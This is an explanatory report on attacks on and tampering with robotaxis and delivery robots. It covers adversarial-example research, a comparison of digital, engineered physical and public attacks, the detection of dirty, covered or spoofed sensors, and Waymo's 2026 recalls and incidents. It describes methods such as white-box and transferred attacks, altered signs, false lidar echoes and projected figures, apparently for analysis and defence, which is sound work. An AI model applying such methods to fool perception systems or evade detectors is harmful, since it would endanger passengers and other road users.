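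Tiny changes to many inputs can add up to a large effect. For example, a very simple model might multiply each of 150,000 numbers by a weight of either 0.01 or -0.01 and add up the results. Changing every number by 0.01 in the worst direction shifts the total by 15. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift it by about 0.04.

The calculation needs θ, so the attacker has to know the whole model. Researchers call this a white-box attack. An attacker without that knowledge can submit pictures and watch the answers, or work out the change on a similar model and hope that it also works on the target. Changes transferred this way are less effective. Mądry and colleagues' hardened models labelled over 95% of handwritten digits and 64% of small photographs correctly when the attacker worked from another model, compared with 89% and 46% under the strongest attacks.

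The limit ε reflects a second assumption, that the attacker needs to go unnoticed. If the change is small enough, a person sees the same picture and would give it the same label. But norms only roughly measure the differences people see. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to spot, yet it is a large change under any of the usual norms.

Mądry and colleagues also used the formula to train models. They chose θ to minimize the average worst-case loss. If that loss is close to zero, hardly any change within the limit can fool the model. This guarantee is useful, but it doesn't cover changes outside the limit, and a coat over a camera far exceeds that limit.

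### Three kinds of attacker

A digital attacker has to get altered data into the machine. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* assumes that the attacker has already broken into the car's systems and knows everything about its perception model. An engineered physical attack changes something in the street instead, such as a sign, but its designer often still needs to know the software. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the attacker has the driving model's parameters, perhaps because the developer used a publicly downloadable model.

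Members of the public can tamper with a robotaxi or street robot without knowing how its software or detection model works. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) distinguishes physical access, which lets somebody move objects near a vehicle or interfere with exposed sensors, from attacks on the model or on the links between components. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026), a survey of attacks involving heat, makes a similar distinction. Its physical attacker can change the scene in front of a thermal camera but has no access to the camera's software or the detection model.

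The table describes typical cases, and there are exceptions to most of the entries.

| | Digital attack | Engineered physical attack | Public tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A wrong output, sometimes a particular one | A misread sign or a missed or imaginary object | To stop, damage, rob or mock a machine, harass its passenger, or make a political point |
| Skill | Expertise in machine learning | Expertise in machine learning or electronics | None |
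| Access | The model's input, often from inside the vehicle's systems | The road or roadside | The street, usually within reach of the machine |
| Knowledge of the model | Complete, or a similar model to practise on | Often complete, or a similar model | None beyond knowing that the machine stops for people and obstacles |
| Cost | Expert time and computing | Expert time, materials and sometimes specialist equipment | Close to nothing, apart from any legal penalty |
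| Visibility | Invisible to people by design | Varies, and often visible | Usually obvious, and sometimes filmed on purpose |
| Machines affected at once | Possibly every machine running the same model, if the attacker can reach its inputs | Those that pass the altered object or come within range | Usually one, plus the traffic behind it |
| Reversibility | Easy if only the input changed, hard if the attacker broke into the system | Usually ends when somebody removes the object or signal | From a cone that somebody lifts off to a car that burns out |
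| Chance of being identified | Depends on the traces left by breaking in or probing the model | Hard to estimate, because nearly all known cases are research tests | The machine often films the act, but many people remain unnamed |
| Who is harmed | Passengers and other road users, if the error affects the driving | Passengers and other road users | The operator, passengers, people stuck behind the machine, and sometimes the tamperer |

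The cars in a fleet generally run the same software, so an alteration that fools one may well fool the others. Tampering has to be repeated on each car, as when Safe Street Rebel went up to them one at a time. But when tampering needs no preparation, the same person can easily do it again, as the Denver case suggests.

The two kinds of attacker differ more in whether they want to be noticed than in cost. Somebody who alters a picture under the formula needs the change to go unnoticed, whereas Safe Street Rebel wanted footage and needed people to notice its campaign. Making attacks easier to see therefore does much less to stop people who want an audience, although it may still deter those who fear embarrassment or arrest.

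### The rules of the game

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues at Google Brain and Princeton objected to how the field had defined its attacker. They found well over fifty papers that used more or less the same rules, under which the attacker receives a random picture and may make only a small change to it, as measured by a mathematical norm. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to follow those rules and could not find a compelling one.

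"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" proposes describing attackers by what they are free to change. The most restricted must make a change that nobody could detect. Others need only keep the content recognisable. For example, someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture heavily because the viewers want to watch and will tolerate it. Some attackers may submit anything that doesn't look suspicious, or anything that carries a required message, as a spammer does. The least restricted may submit whatever they like. People who tamper with robotaxis mostly belong in this last group, since they rarely care whether the result looks natural.

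The altered stop sign was a common example in the papers that Gilmer and colleagues criticised. They pointed out that making one takes a lot of effort and expertise, whereas somebody who wanted to cause a crash could vandalise the sign by ordinary means. Signs also blow over in the wind, and some junctions that should have one don't, so a car has to cope with a missing sign whether or not anybody attacks it. A sign reader that resisted tiny alterations but made more mistakes with ordinary signs would not obviously be an improvement.

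They also tested Mądry and colleagues' digit model, then the best defended of its kind. They changed only the background of each picture, and although the changes were obvious, a person could still read the digit. The model had no resistance to them. It had learned to withstand the kinds of changes allowed in its training, but not cruder ones.

The critique by Gilmer and colleagues has a limit for street robots, because it still defined success as making the model mislabel something. They added that if an attacker can reach the goal more easily without any labelling error, the game may leave out something important about the system's security. Stopping a robotaxi by standing in front of it is a clear example.

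### What real attackers do

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) examined evidence of attacks on working systems. They first searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures, and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

The researchers then examined a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector was unsure about 9,174 pages. Two of the researchers reviewed about half of these before they had found 100 that might plausibly be adversarial examples. The phishers had mostly used simple tricks, some of them decades old, such as blurring or cropping a logo or altering a company's name.

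The sample contains only pages the detector was unsure about, so it would have missed any page with computed changes that made the detector confidently wrong. Apruzzese and colleagues also admit that nobody can tell for certain from a page how it was made, and they acknowledge that real attackers may compute gradients. The study is good evidence that simple methods are common and work, but much weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are absent.

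Facebook's spam defence has four layers, and the models that judge an image or a text come last. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer caught him. Researchers often measure the difficulty of an attack by counting queries, the attempts sent to a model. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team of two used only 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, which makes the winners look more efficient. But the third-placed team was one man who finished in 12 days, while the winners submitted their last entry on day 42. Counting queries would make even less sense for coning, because a person with a cone doesn't send the model any.

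Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning, of which only 20% included experiments on real systems and 27% never mentioned economics. They recommend that threat models cover the entire system and include what an attack costs the attacker and what a defence costs the defender. This advice applies well to robots on the street. The phishing evidence applies less well, because phishers work for money and have to avoid detection, whereas many people who bother robots want neither money nor secrecy. Both groups still have good reason to choose an easy method over a hard one.

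Later work broadly supports the criticism. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* surveyed 271 people who use AI in industry. Each of the six most studied kinds of attack could apply to somebody's system, but researchers often gave the attacker information that outsiders rarely have. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about attacks on network intrusion detection software, though it relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that nobody has shown a real intruder using gradients.

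Kevin Eykholt, who led the well-known 2017 tests of altered stop signs, has since questioned the field's assumptions. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) criticized a published attack on software that flags suspicious access to hospital records. Even the weaker version of the attack required knowledge of nearly 25,000 record requests in a week, while a doctor who saw 20 patients a day would know of about 140. Staff with enough access to learn the rest could probably bypass the software altogether. Similarly, if a stranger can rewrite what a robotaxi's cameras send to its computer, the company has a much more serious security problem than a misread sign.

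### In defence of small changes

The formula is still useful. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives three reasons to study it, two of which don't involve a real attacker: to find out how badly a system can fail in the worst case, and to measure progress towards human abilities. A faint pattern across a photograph doesn't fool people, so a model that it does fool has learned something different from what its makers intended. A deliberate search for failures can also find weaknesses that ordinary testing would miss, which matters for a car that drives millions of miles.

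*Safetywashing* (2024), whose title refers to presenting general progress in AI as progress in safety, tested how closely scores on safety benchmarks track a model's general capabilities. Scores on some adversarial robustness benchmarks may simply rise as models become more capable, while other benchmarks seem to measure something distinct. The defence therefore holds for some of this research and has to be made separately for each benchmark.

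In the paper itself, Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, gave part of the case for studying small changes, which he sees as basic research that may later matter for security. He also argued that the number of errors a model makes is often less important than whether an attacker can easily find them, repeat them and use them against other models. On this view, an error that thousands of identical cars share is more dangerous than a larger number of scattered ones.

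He accepted that defences have drawbacks and that their value depends on how often attackers turn up. In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a hardened model was better than an ordinary one only if attackers using the assumed method were present at least 7.1% of the time. Nobody has shown that robotaxis face computed attacks at close to that rate, although the threshold is specific to those models and would change if some errors were much worse than others.

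Apruzzese and colleagues accept that skilled attackers may also appear later, and their paper reprints an exchange between Battista Biggio, who studies attacks on machine learning, and staff of the security company Sophos. Biggio argued that such research makes attacks harder and shows that models have not learned what people expect. Konstantin Berlin, Sophos's head of AI, answered that cybercrime is a business, and that the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces varied attacks with no telltale pattern, not computing the alteration. Biggio replied that his team had meant only to show that some designs are much less secure and need improvement, not to get past a complete commercial product. Apruzzese and colleagues thought that both had a point, since Sophos was worried about large-scale attacks and the researchers had subtler ones in mind.

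For robotaxis, the subtle attacker would probably be someone who wanted to injure a particular passenger or disrupt a whole fleet. None of the street incidents reported so far looks like that, but the harm could be much greater than from a traffic cone, so a low probability isn't enough reason to dismiss the threat. Someone who found a shared weakness in software whose code and parameters are public would also make similar attacks much easier for others. Companies have reason to prepare for both kinds of attacker, but preparing for one doesn't necessarily protect against the other.

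### Exploiting errors and exploiting correct behaviour

Under the definition in Apruzzese and colleagues' paper, an adversarial example requires a model to label the original input correctly and the altered one wrongly, even though the true label has not changed. A person who blocks a robotaxi by standing in front of it exploits correct behaviour, because the model detects a person who is really there and the car waits.

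A more accurate model would not stop a person from blocking the car. Even if the model correctly predicted that the person meant to stay there all night, the car still could not drive forward, because hitting the person would be wrong. The prediction could only help the car decide whether to call for help or turn round.

A cone placed in the road raises a slightly different problem, because a human driver who knew it was a prank would drive round it, but the car usually doesn't know. If a prankster's cone and a road crew's cone produce the same sensor data, software that uses only that data must treat them alike, however accurate it is. Telling them apart takes further information, such as a record of planned roadworks or a video of somebody putting the cone down. Better cone recognition may even make cars easier to stop this way, but a car that overlooked some cones would be more likely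 to drive into a trench.

People can also take advantage of a car's caution in milder ways, without causing it to misread them. Passengers interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis* (2026) complained that the cars drove so cautiously that other vehicles cut in front of them. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) describes how a car that always gives way can end up making no progress, because pedestrians learn to claim priority every time.

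Soni and Fox's remedy changes the car's driving rule but not its sensing. In their model, a car sometimes holds its course, creating a very small risk of collision or a larger risk of coming uncomfortably close. They tested this with a real vehicle and volunteers under safety restrictions, and the model fitted the pedestrians' behaviour well. However, it assumes that both sides want to get past each other and lose something by waiting. Someone who wants to trap the car doesn't mind waiting, so it would take a greater threat to move them, and that would be hard to justify.

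The claim about correct behaviour does not hold for spoofing. When false laser echoes hid a real car from a research vehicle, or a projected figure made a Tesla brake, the system misperceived its surroundings. Better sensors and models can reduce such errors, as newer lidars did in some of the tests. Braking for the projected figure was an error because no pedestrian was there, and Nassi and colleagues' own check of lighting and depth was designed to reject such images. Apruzzese and colleagues stretch the word "correct" too far when they apply it to this response on the grounds that developers deliberately make cars give priority to human shapes.

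A convincing fake sign is a harder kind of attack to categorize. If somebody puts up a sign that looks exactly like a real one, the software can read it correctly and still be wrong to treat it as belonging there. A more accurate classifier would not help, but a map or a view of the rest of the junction might. If people still read an altered sign correctly but software doesn't, that is an ordinary model error, and better training is a reasonable response.

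Covering a camera falls between attacks that exploit the model's errors and attacks that barely involve the model, such as kicking over a delivery robot. The model can't recover what a covered camera never recorded, so if the other sensors can't make up for the loss, stopping is correct. If they can and the machine stops anyway, the tamperer has exploited a weakness that engineers could reduce.

Most of the incidents reported by journalists and police are blocking, coning or plain damage, but these reports probably understate deception. A crowd around a car is obvious, whereas a car that obeyed a fake sign or braked for a false image might appear to have made a mistake, and the company could log it as one.

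## Detecting tampering

A company can log a fake sign or a false image correctly only if software on the car, or a person who watches the video later, works out what happened. The driving software must also decide within a fraction of a second whether to rely on a sensor's reading. Most published methods are meant to help with that decision. They look for a sensor that is working badly or a reading that is implausible, so mud, a broken part and a prank can all set off the same alarm.

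A tampering detector's detection rate is the share of tampering cases it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. The share of alarms that are correct depends on both rates and on the base rate, which is how common tampering is among all the cases the detector checks.

### Dirty and covered sensors

Dirt on a lens is easiest to detect when the car is moving, because the street moves through the camera's picture while the dirt stays in the same place. Software can compare many frames and mark the patches that never change. A fully covered camera is even easier to detect, because its picture goes dark or blank while the cameras beside it still show the street.

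The software then has to estimate how bad the dirt is and where it lies. *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) compares two ways of doing this. Tile-level detection divides the picture into blocks and labels each one, while semantic segmentation labels every pixel, which gives a finer outline. Position matters because a smear low in the picture could hide a child at the kerb, while one across the sky hides almost nothing the car needs to see.

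Engineers train and score such detectors on images that people have labeled for dirt, and the labelers disagree about how badly a given tile is soiled. If two careful labelers differ on one tile in ten, a detector whose output differs from the labels on one tile in ten may be as accurate as either of them.

Next, the car cleans the sensor and checks again. Cleaning can remove a film of dust but not a coat. If the patch is still there, the software can rely less on that camera, or the car can slow down or stop.

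Blocked lidar is harder to recognise, because missing echoes can also have harmless causes. A pulse aimed at open sky never comes back, and *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* also lists dark materials that reflect too little laser light for the sensor to register. The software therefore needs a reference for what should be there, which can be a map, data from a neighbouring lidar or the same lidar's data from a moment earlier.

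Some faults leave a sensor running but giving wrong readings. *Synthesizing and Identifying Noise Levels in Autonomous Vehicle Camera Radar Datasets* (2025) describes a car passing a power transformer whose electrical interference disrupts its radar. The car in front brakes, the radar places it much further away than it is, and the two collide. A check for missing data would not catch this, because the radar keeps sending distances. The paper proposes estimating how degraded each signal is, so that the software can adjust how much it relies on it. The researchers believed they were the first to do this on three-dimensional camera and radar data.

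None of these checks identifies a cause. A sudden change hints at tampering, but spray from a lorry is also sudden, and a dirt detector may not be able to tell an egg from a bird dropping. The cause hardly matters for driving, since the car loses the same part of its view either way. The company does need to know the cause, and the best evidence is usually footage from the cameras that were still clean.

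### Comparing sensors, maps and earlier frames

False objects often fool one kind of sensor and not another. A lidar won't detect a person's shape in a flat picture of a pedestrian, and a camera won't show an object where a false laser echo makes the lidar register one. Nassi and colleagues' camera-only check for projected images raised no false alarms in its test, and few defences have such clear test results.

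A detector that raises no false alarms in n harmless cases could still plausibly have a real false-alarm rate as high as about 3/n. If it raises none on 3,000 harmless images, for example, its real rate could still be one in 1,000. At that rate, a fleet that passed a million pedestrians a week would have about 1,000 false alarms a week, and each would mean disregarding a person who was really there.

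How a car combines its sensors also affects which mistakes it makes. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 1% of real objects and each report a false object in 1% of empty scenes, with independent errors. If the car brakes when either sensor detects something, it misses only 0.01% of real objects but brakes needlessly in about 2% of empty scenes. If it brakes only when both agree, it brakes needlessly in 0.01% of empty scenes but misses about 2% of real objects. Requiring agreement therefore helps the car ignore phantom pedestrians but makes it more likely to miss real ones. The independence assumption is optimistic, since fog can degrade both sensors at once.

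A stored map can supply a stop sign that the camera misses, and people on the street cannot alter the map. It is less useful for exposing a fake sign, because a sign missing from the map may be new. Cones, tape and officers are temporary and mostly absent from maps, so maps help least against the most common kinds of tampering.

Software can also look for tampering by comparing what a sensor sees now with earlier frames. *LiDAR-based Dynamic Blockage Prediction* (2026) uses recorded lidar data to model how vehicles move around each other, both in normal traffic and when something blocks the view. On the road, the software picks the model that fits best, predicts coming blockages and flags movements that don't fit. The research covers views blocked by other traffic, so the method would need separate tests with a hand over the sensor. But the principle applies to both cases, since the software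 has to notice that something it expected to see has gone. Nagata and colleagues' defence for a vehicle's location uses the same idea.

### Touch, lifting and impact

The inertial sensors that measure a machine's motion can also detect rough handling. When a robot stands level, the accelerometer on its vertical axis reads 1 g. If somebody tips the robot by an angle θ, that reading falls to g cos θ, which is 0.5 g at 60 degrees and zero when the robot lies on its side. A kick appears as a short spike. If the robot changes position while its wheels are still, somebody is probably carrying or dragging it.

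Dropping off a kerb or hitting a dog also causes a spike in the readings. Software can discard some of these spikes by checking what the wheels were doing and what the cameras recorded just before. The sensor can clearly detect that a robot is lying on its side, but not whether a vandal or a steep ramp tipped it over. Pushing is also ambiguous. Some passers-by in Yu and colleagues' videos pushed delivery robots to free them, so an alarm that sounded at the first touch would also go off when people were trying to help.

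For a robotaxi, sensing contact matters far more for injuries than for vandalism. The robotaxi that pulled over with a pedestrian underneath might have stayed still if it had detected unusual resistance when it started moving. It seems right for software to treat unexplained contact as a possible injury before considering an attack.

### Judging whether somebody is hostile

Brščić and colleagues' mall robot could act on a rough estimate of the risk of abuse because its mistakes did little harm. If it moved away from a harmless child, the child missed a minute with it. A delivery robot that moved away from everyone who approached would never reach its destination, and a robotaxi in traffic often has no room to move away.

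Friendly and hostile people also do similar things at first. If software had flagged all 24 helpers and all 14 people who interfered in the TikTok videos, about 37% of its alarms would have been right. The ratio of helpers to people who interfere could be quite different on an ordinary pavement.

Staying in a car's path is better evidence of tampering than approaching the car. A pedestrian who is crossing leaves the path within seconds, so someone who stays there when the way to the pavement is clear is doing something else. Even then, the person may be ill or guarding someone who has fallen. Software can detect that the wait is unusual without inferring a motive, and an unusual wait is enough to justify asking for help.

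Some patterns of tampering appear only when a company compares incidents across its fleet. Each of the Denver coning incidents might have looked like an ordinary blocked lane, but a company investigator attributed about 30 of them to one man. Linking incidents this way requires storing and searching footage of public streets, and critics of these machines already object to them as surveillance. It could also introduce bias. If staff had mostly reported teenagers in one neighbourhood, a model trained on those reports would be more likely to flag other teenagers there.

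### Asking a person to look

When the software cannot resolve a situation, it can send images and a question to a remote assistant. A person recognises a street party, a protest or a joke far more readily than a detector trained on road objects. But the assistant sees only what the car's sensors provide. If somebody has covered a camera, the assistant loses that view too. A misleading cone that looks genuine in the images can fool both the software and the assistant. In one case, a remote assistant's wrong answer sent a Waymo past a school bus.

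Staffing is another limit. Waymo's figures for February 2026 work out to one assistant on duty for about every 43 cars. That may be ample on a normal day, when few cars need help at once, but it is much less adequate during a power cut or a protest that stops many cars in one district.

Operators are more willing to disclose that these systems exist than how well they work, and the companies that Senator Markey questioned would not even say how often staff step in. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how often the checks detect interference or wrongly flag people, though they can list many of the checks.

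### Whether a cone or a gesture is genuine

Sensor checks don't help much with a prankster's traffic cone, because the cone is really there. They leave open whether someone had a good reason to put it there.

If a road authority's records show a closure at that spot, the cone is almost certainly genuine. The lack of a record doesn't show that the cone is a prank, because it may mark a burst pipe or a crash from ten minutes ago, before anybody had time to file a notice. A missing electronic notice from a road crew would be just as inconclusive for as long as some crews forgot to send them. Footage of the person who put the cone down is useful to the police afterwards, but it may not show whether the cone is genuine, since a worker could be out of uniform and a prankster could wear a yellow jacket.

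A cone resting on the car is an exception. Road crews don't close lanes that way, so the detector can classify it as tampering with near certainty. The car still shouldn't simply drive off, because the cone may be blocking a sensor or may fall into traffic, and the person who left it may be standing beside the wheels.

Gestures raise the same question with higher stakes. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan asks what happens if the person waving a car through a red light isn't a police officer. A false signal to stop only delays the car, while a false signal to go could send it into crossing traffic. The car should therefore need little evidence to obey a signal to stop and much more to obey a signal to go, such as a uniform and a patrol car with its lights on. It should check the junction for traffic in either case. One drawback is that robotaxis will ignore a bystander who waves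 them on to help clear a jam after a crash.

### The 2026 recalls and the freeway ban

Besides obeying false signals, a car can ignore real ones, as Waymo's cars did repeatedly on American freeways in 2026. On 11 April, one car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned roadworks. Five more did so on 19 April. The company restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes, but on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into active roadworks.

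These dates come from Waymo's filing for the first recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo gave two causes, which could occur together. The software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone, and it sometimes put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards. The second cause matters for the design of tampering detectors because a car can detect a cone and still drive past it if the software gives something else priority. Labelling some cones "probably fake" would add another way for this to happen.

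The recall covered all 3,871 cars with Waymo's fifth-generation system that could drive on freeways without a person at the wheel. Because Waymo owns the cars, the recall was a software update. The company began it on 16 June, resumed freeway trips on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. The new software was better at recognising roadworks, ranked them higher among hazards and slowed the car as soon as it detected that it might be in them. Staff could also do more to help a car that had entered a closure. Waymo's filing gives no figure for how often the new software would slow down for roadworks that weren't there.

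Phil Koopman's *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* treats the recall as the third time the company had rushed out a repair that didn't hold. It points out that seven more entries followed the "operational mitigations" made after the Phoenix entries. Incidents that autumn supported his criticism. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November.

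On 5 November, three Waymos entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass a line of California Highway Patrol vehicles on Highway 280. The officers were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars with their lights on weave across all the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. The Waymo went briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. Hogan's own first traffic break puzzled him, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police car. He argues that much of driving is social behaviour like this, with no written rule to program.

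California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, effective 11 November. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that the cars posed an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering active construction zones where people were working (*California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). He told KQED that the latest incidents happened after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed 18 May (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). The ban doesn't cover ordinary streets and lasts until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. Waymo said the encounters on Route 101 had caused no collisions or injuries. It also paused freeway driving in the rest of the country, which affected five of its 13 operating areas in all (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

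Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, covering 4,488 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems. One concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no finished remedy for that problem and kept the cars off freeways in the meantime. The other concerned officers directing traffic by hand. Cars with software older than a 17 September update could stop for an officer's signal and then fail to stay stopped, according to 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), a short item from a Chinese news outlet. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that this recall followed a collision in which the car had obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo finished installing the fix on 6 November.

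In that collision, the car had apparently recognised the gesture, because it had already obeyed it. It then seems to have failed to remember the order to wait once it could no longer see the person who gave it. Waymo had a similar problem with school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that were stopped or stopping for a bus with flashing red lights and then moved on before the bus had finished. In November 2026 the agency opened an inquiry into whether the recall repair had worked, and Claims Journal reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had installed the repair.

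The hand-signal fault should surely be fixed by keeping the car stopped until somebody releases it or staff intervene, but this would also prolong stops caused by false signals. Making cars more cautious around cones has a similar drawback. The reported freeway entries involved real closures, not tampering, and they created pressure only to make the cars stop more readily. Entering closures led to two recalls and a ban for Waymo, while stopping for a prankster's cone causes a delay and perhaps a cleaning bill. The next versions of the software may well be easier to stop with a cone, which would be a reasonable tradeoff.

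### Why an alarm rarely justifies driving on

The numbers explain why even a good detector shouldn't change this. Take 100,000 encounters between robotaxis and cones, of which 100 are malicious and 99,900 genuine. These figures are only for illustration, because nobody has published the true ones. A detector catches 95% of the malicious cones and raises a false alarm for 1% of the genuine ones. It therefore gives 95 true alarms and 999 false ones, and the chance that an alarm is right is

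95 / (95 + 999) ≈ 8.7%

The detector flags nearly all malicious cones and only 1% of genuine ones, but genuine cones are so much more common that more than nine in ten alarms concern a real closure.

Now suppose that entering a real closure is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, because there may be workers or a trench behind the cones. If the cars drove on after all 1,094 alarms, they would enter 999 real closures, which is as bad as 999,000 needless stops. If they stopped every time, they would make 95 needless stops. Driving on is worthwhile only if the odds that the cone was placed maliciously are better than 1,000 to 1, and here they are about 1 to 10. With the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one genuine cone in 100 to about one in a million to make driving on worthwhile.

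A remote assistant improves the odds but doesn't meet that standard. Suppose the assistant reviews all 1,094 alarms, correctly dismisses 90% of the malicious cones and wrongly dismisses 5% of the genuine ones. About 86 cars would then drive on past a prank and 50 would drive into a real closure. To break even, the assistant could wrongly dismiss only about one genuine cone in 12,000. Reviewing the same pictures again is unlikely to achieve that. Somebody has to get new information, perhaps by calling the road authority or sending a person to the scene.

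So the detector is mainly useful after the car has stopped. An alarm can get a human involved sooner, preserve the video and warn the company that a person may be nearby, and a false alarm then takes up only a little staff time. If each review took a minute, reviewing all 1,094 alarms would take about 18 hours per 100,000 encounters.

This conclusion depends on the assumed costs and the base rate, though it is less sensitive to them than one might expect. The table varies how many of the 100,000 cones are malicious and keeps the detector the same. Its last column gives the break-even cost of entering a real closure. Below that cost, driving on after an alarm would be cheaper on average.

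| Malicious cones | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right | Break-even cost of entering a real closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 999 | 8.7% | 0.1 needless stops |
| 1,000 | 950 | 990 | 49% | 1 needless stop |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 900 | 91% | 11 needless stops |
| 50,000 | 47,500 | 500 | 99% | 95 needless stops |

If entering a closure is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should stop even if half of all cones are placed maliciously. In the first row, the tampering alarm is so likely to be wrong that the car should stop even if entering a closure is no worse than a needless stop.

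The figure of 1,000 is a guess, and there are arguments for lowering it. One is that nobody reported a collision or an injury in the 11 closed-lane incidents of October and November, but this is weak evidence. If the entries were independent, a collision risk as high as 24% per entry would still be compatible with this record.

Needless stops can also do more harm than the example assumes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes of driverless Waymos between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Other drivers made many of the serious mistakes, and when the Waymo was at fault, it had almost always been too cautious. In one case it had stopped on a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge. If a needless stop on a fast road were 100 times as harmful as one on a quiet street, the ratio in the example would fall from 1,000 to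 10. The car should then still stop at the base rate in the first row, but not at the base rate in the third row, where a tenth of the cones are malicious.

The ratio could also be low on a quiet street, where a car can pass a cone at walking pace with a clear view of the road beyond and brake for anything it meets. If a campaign like the one in San Francisco had made false cones common there, a good detector could be enough to justify driving on. It would not be enough on a freeway at night with a crew somewhere behind the cones.

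## Responding safely once tampering is suspected

A needless stop on a quiet street usually wastes a few minutes. It can be much more serious when someone outside wants to frighten or hurt the passengers, because the car stays stopped for an attacker as it would for any pedestrian. This has happened to several people in San Francisco and Los Angeles, four of whom have described it in detail.

### Passengers who could not drive away

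In autumn 2024, Amina Green was riding in a Waymo stopped at a red light in San Francisco when a man stood in front of it. He left, came back with a second man, and the two demanded her phone number. Green repeatedly asked them to move. According to KQED, which called her Amina V., the car's screen displayed a message saying that Waymo would help her shortly. The men left after a few minutes, but the car did not move. Green pressed the support button, staff asked if she was all right, and the car set off. Staff offered to involve the police, but she declined.

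Anders Sorman-Nilsson, a technology author, had a similar experience in Los Angeles the following May. Five men on e-bikes surrounded his Waymo, banged on the windows and told him to open up. They gave up after about five minutes, according to The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack*, a reprint of a New York Times report.

In January 2026, a man in San Francisco punched the windows of a Waymo carrying Doug Fulop and two other passengers, tried to lift the car and open its doors, and shouted that he wanted to kill them. The passengers called the police and Waymo's support line. Waymo's staff stayed on the phone but said they would not direct the car away while somebody was standing nearby, and that the passengers would be fine with the doors locked. After about six minutes, bystanders began cheering the man on, which distracted him, and he moved far enough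 away for the car to leave. The police arrived shortly afterwards, and their report supports Fulop's account.

The longest of the four attacks took place late at night on 9 May 2026, also in San Francisco, when two men attacked a Waymo with Sherman Watson in the front passenger seat. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, reports that for about ten minutes Watson could neither sound the horn nor get customer service to move the car, while the men shattered the windscreen in front of him. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599* (2026) adds that he reported a possible cut from the glass and later sought therapy. Both summaries draw on Watson's interview with the San Francisco Chronicle, so they are not independent.

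Waymo's staff talked to passengers, checked on them and offered to help with the police. They would not move the car for Fulop or Watson. The Star points out that a taxi driver would have driven away from Fulop's attacker.

Sorman-Nilsson nevertheless said he had felt safe. He thought a human driver might have panicked and made things worse, or made him hand his wallet to the thieves, and he was reassured that the car's cameras were recording the men. Green said she had felt like "a sitting duck" but still preferred Waymo to ride-hailing, where drivers had watched videos at the wheel or made her uncomfortable. She was comparing all her rides, most of which involve no attack, so a human driver could still be more useful during an attack. Fulop stopped using Waymo for a while and said he would avoid it at night unless the company changed its policy.

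None of the four reported a serious injury, but that is weak evidence about the next attack. Even if one in five such attacks caused a serious injury, four in a row without one would happen about 41% of the time. Better evidence comes from Gazetteer SF's *Viral incident shows passenger stuck in Waymo*, whose reporter looked for cases of passengers being violently assaulted or robbed in a robotaxi in late 2024 and found none, though such a case would probably have made the news.

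Waymo described Fulop's attack as a "rare occurrence" but gave no rate. The company reported 400,000 rides a week in February 2026. At that volume, one attack per million rides would mean about 21 attacks a year. Phil Koopman told Gazetteer SF that the problem becomes pressing as a company grows from 100 cars to 1,000 and then 10,000.

### What a car or its operator can do

Each possible response carries risks for the passengers, for the person outside and for other traffic. The table gives the main ones.

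| Response | Passengers | Person outside | Other traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait with the doors locked | Safe for as long as the doors and windows hold | Almost no risk from the car | The lane stays blocked |
| Creep forward through a clear gap | Ends the attack if it works | Could step or fall into the car's path | Clears the lane, but the car may pull out in front of others |
| Reverse | Ends the attack if it works | Same as creeping forward, and somebody else may be behind the car | Could hit or obstruct the vehicle behind |
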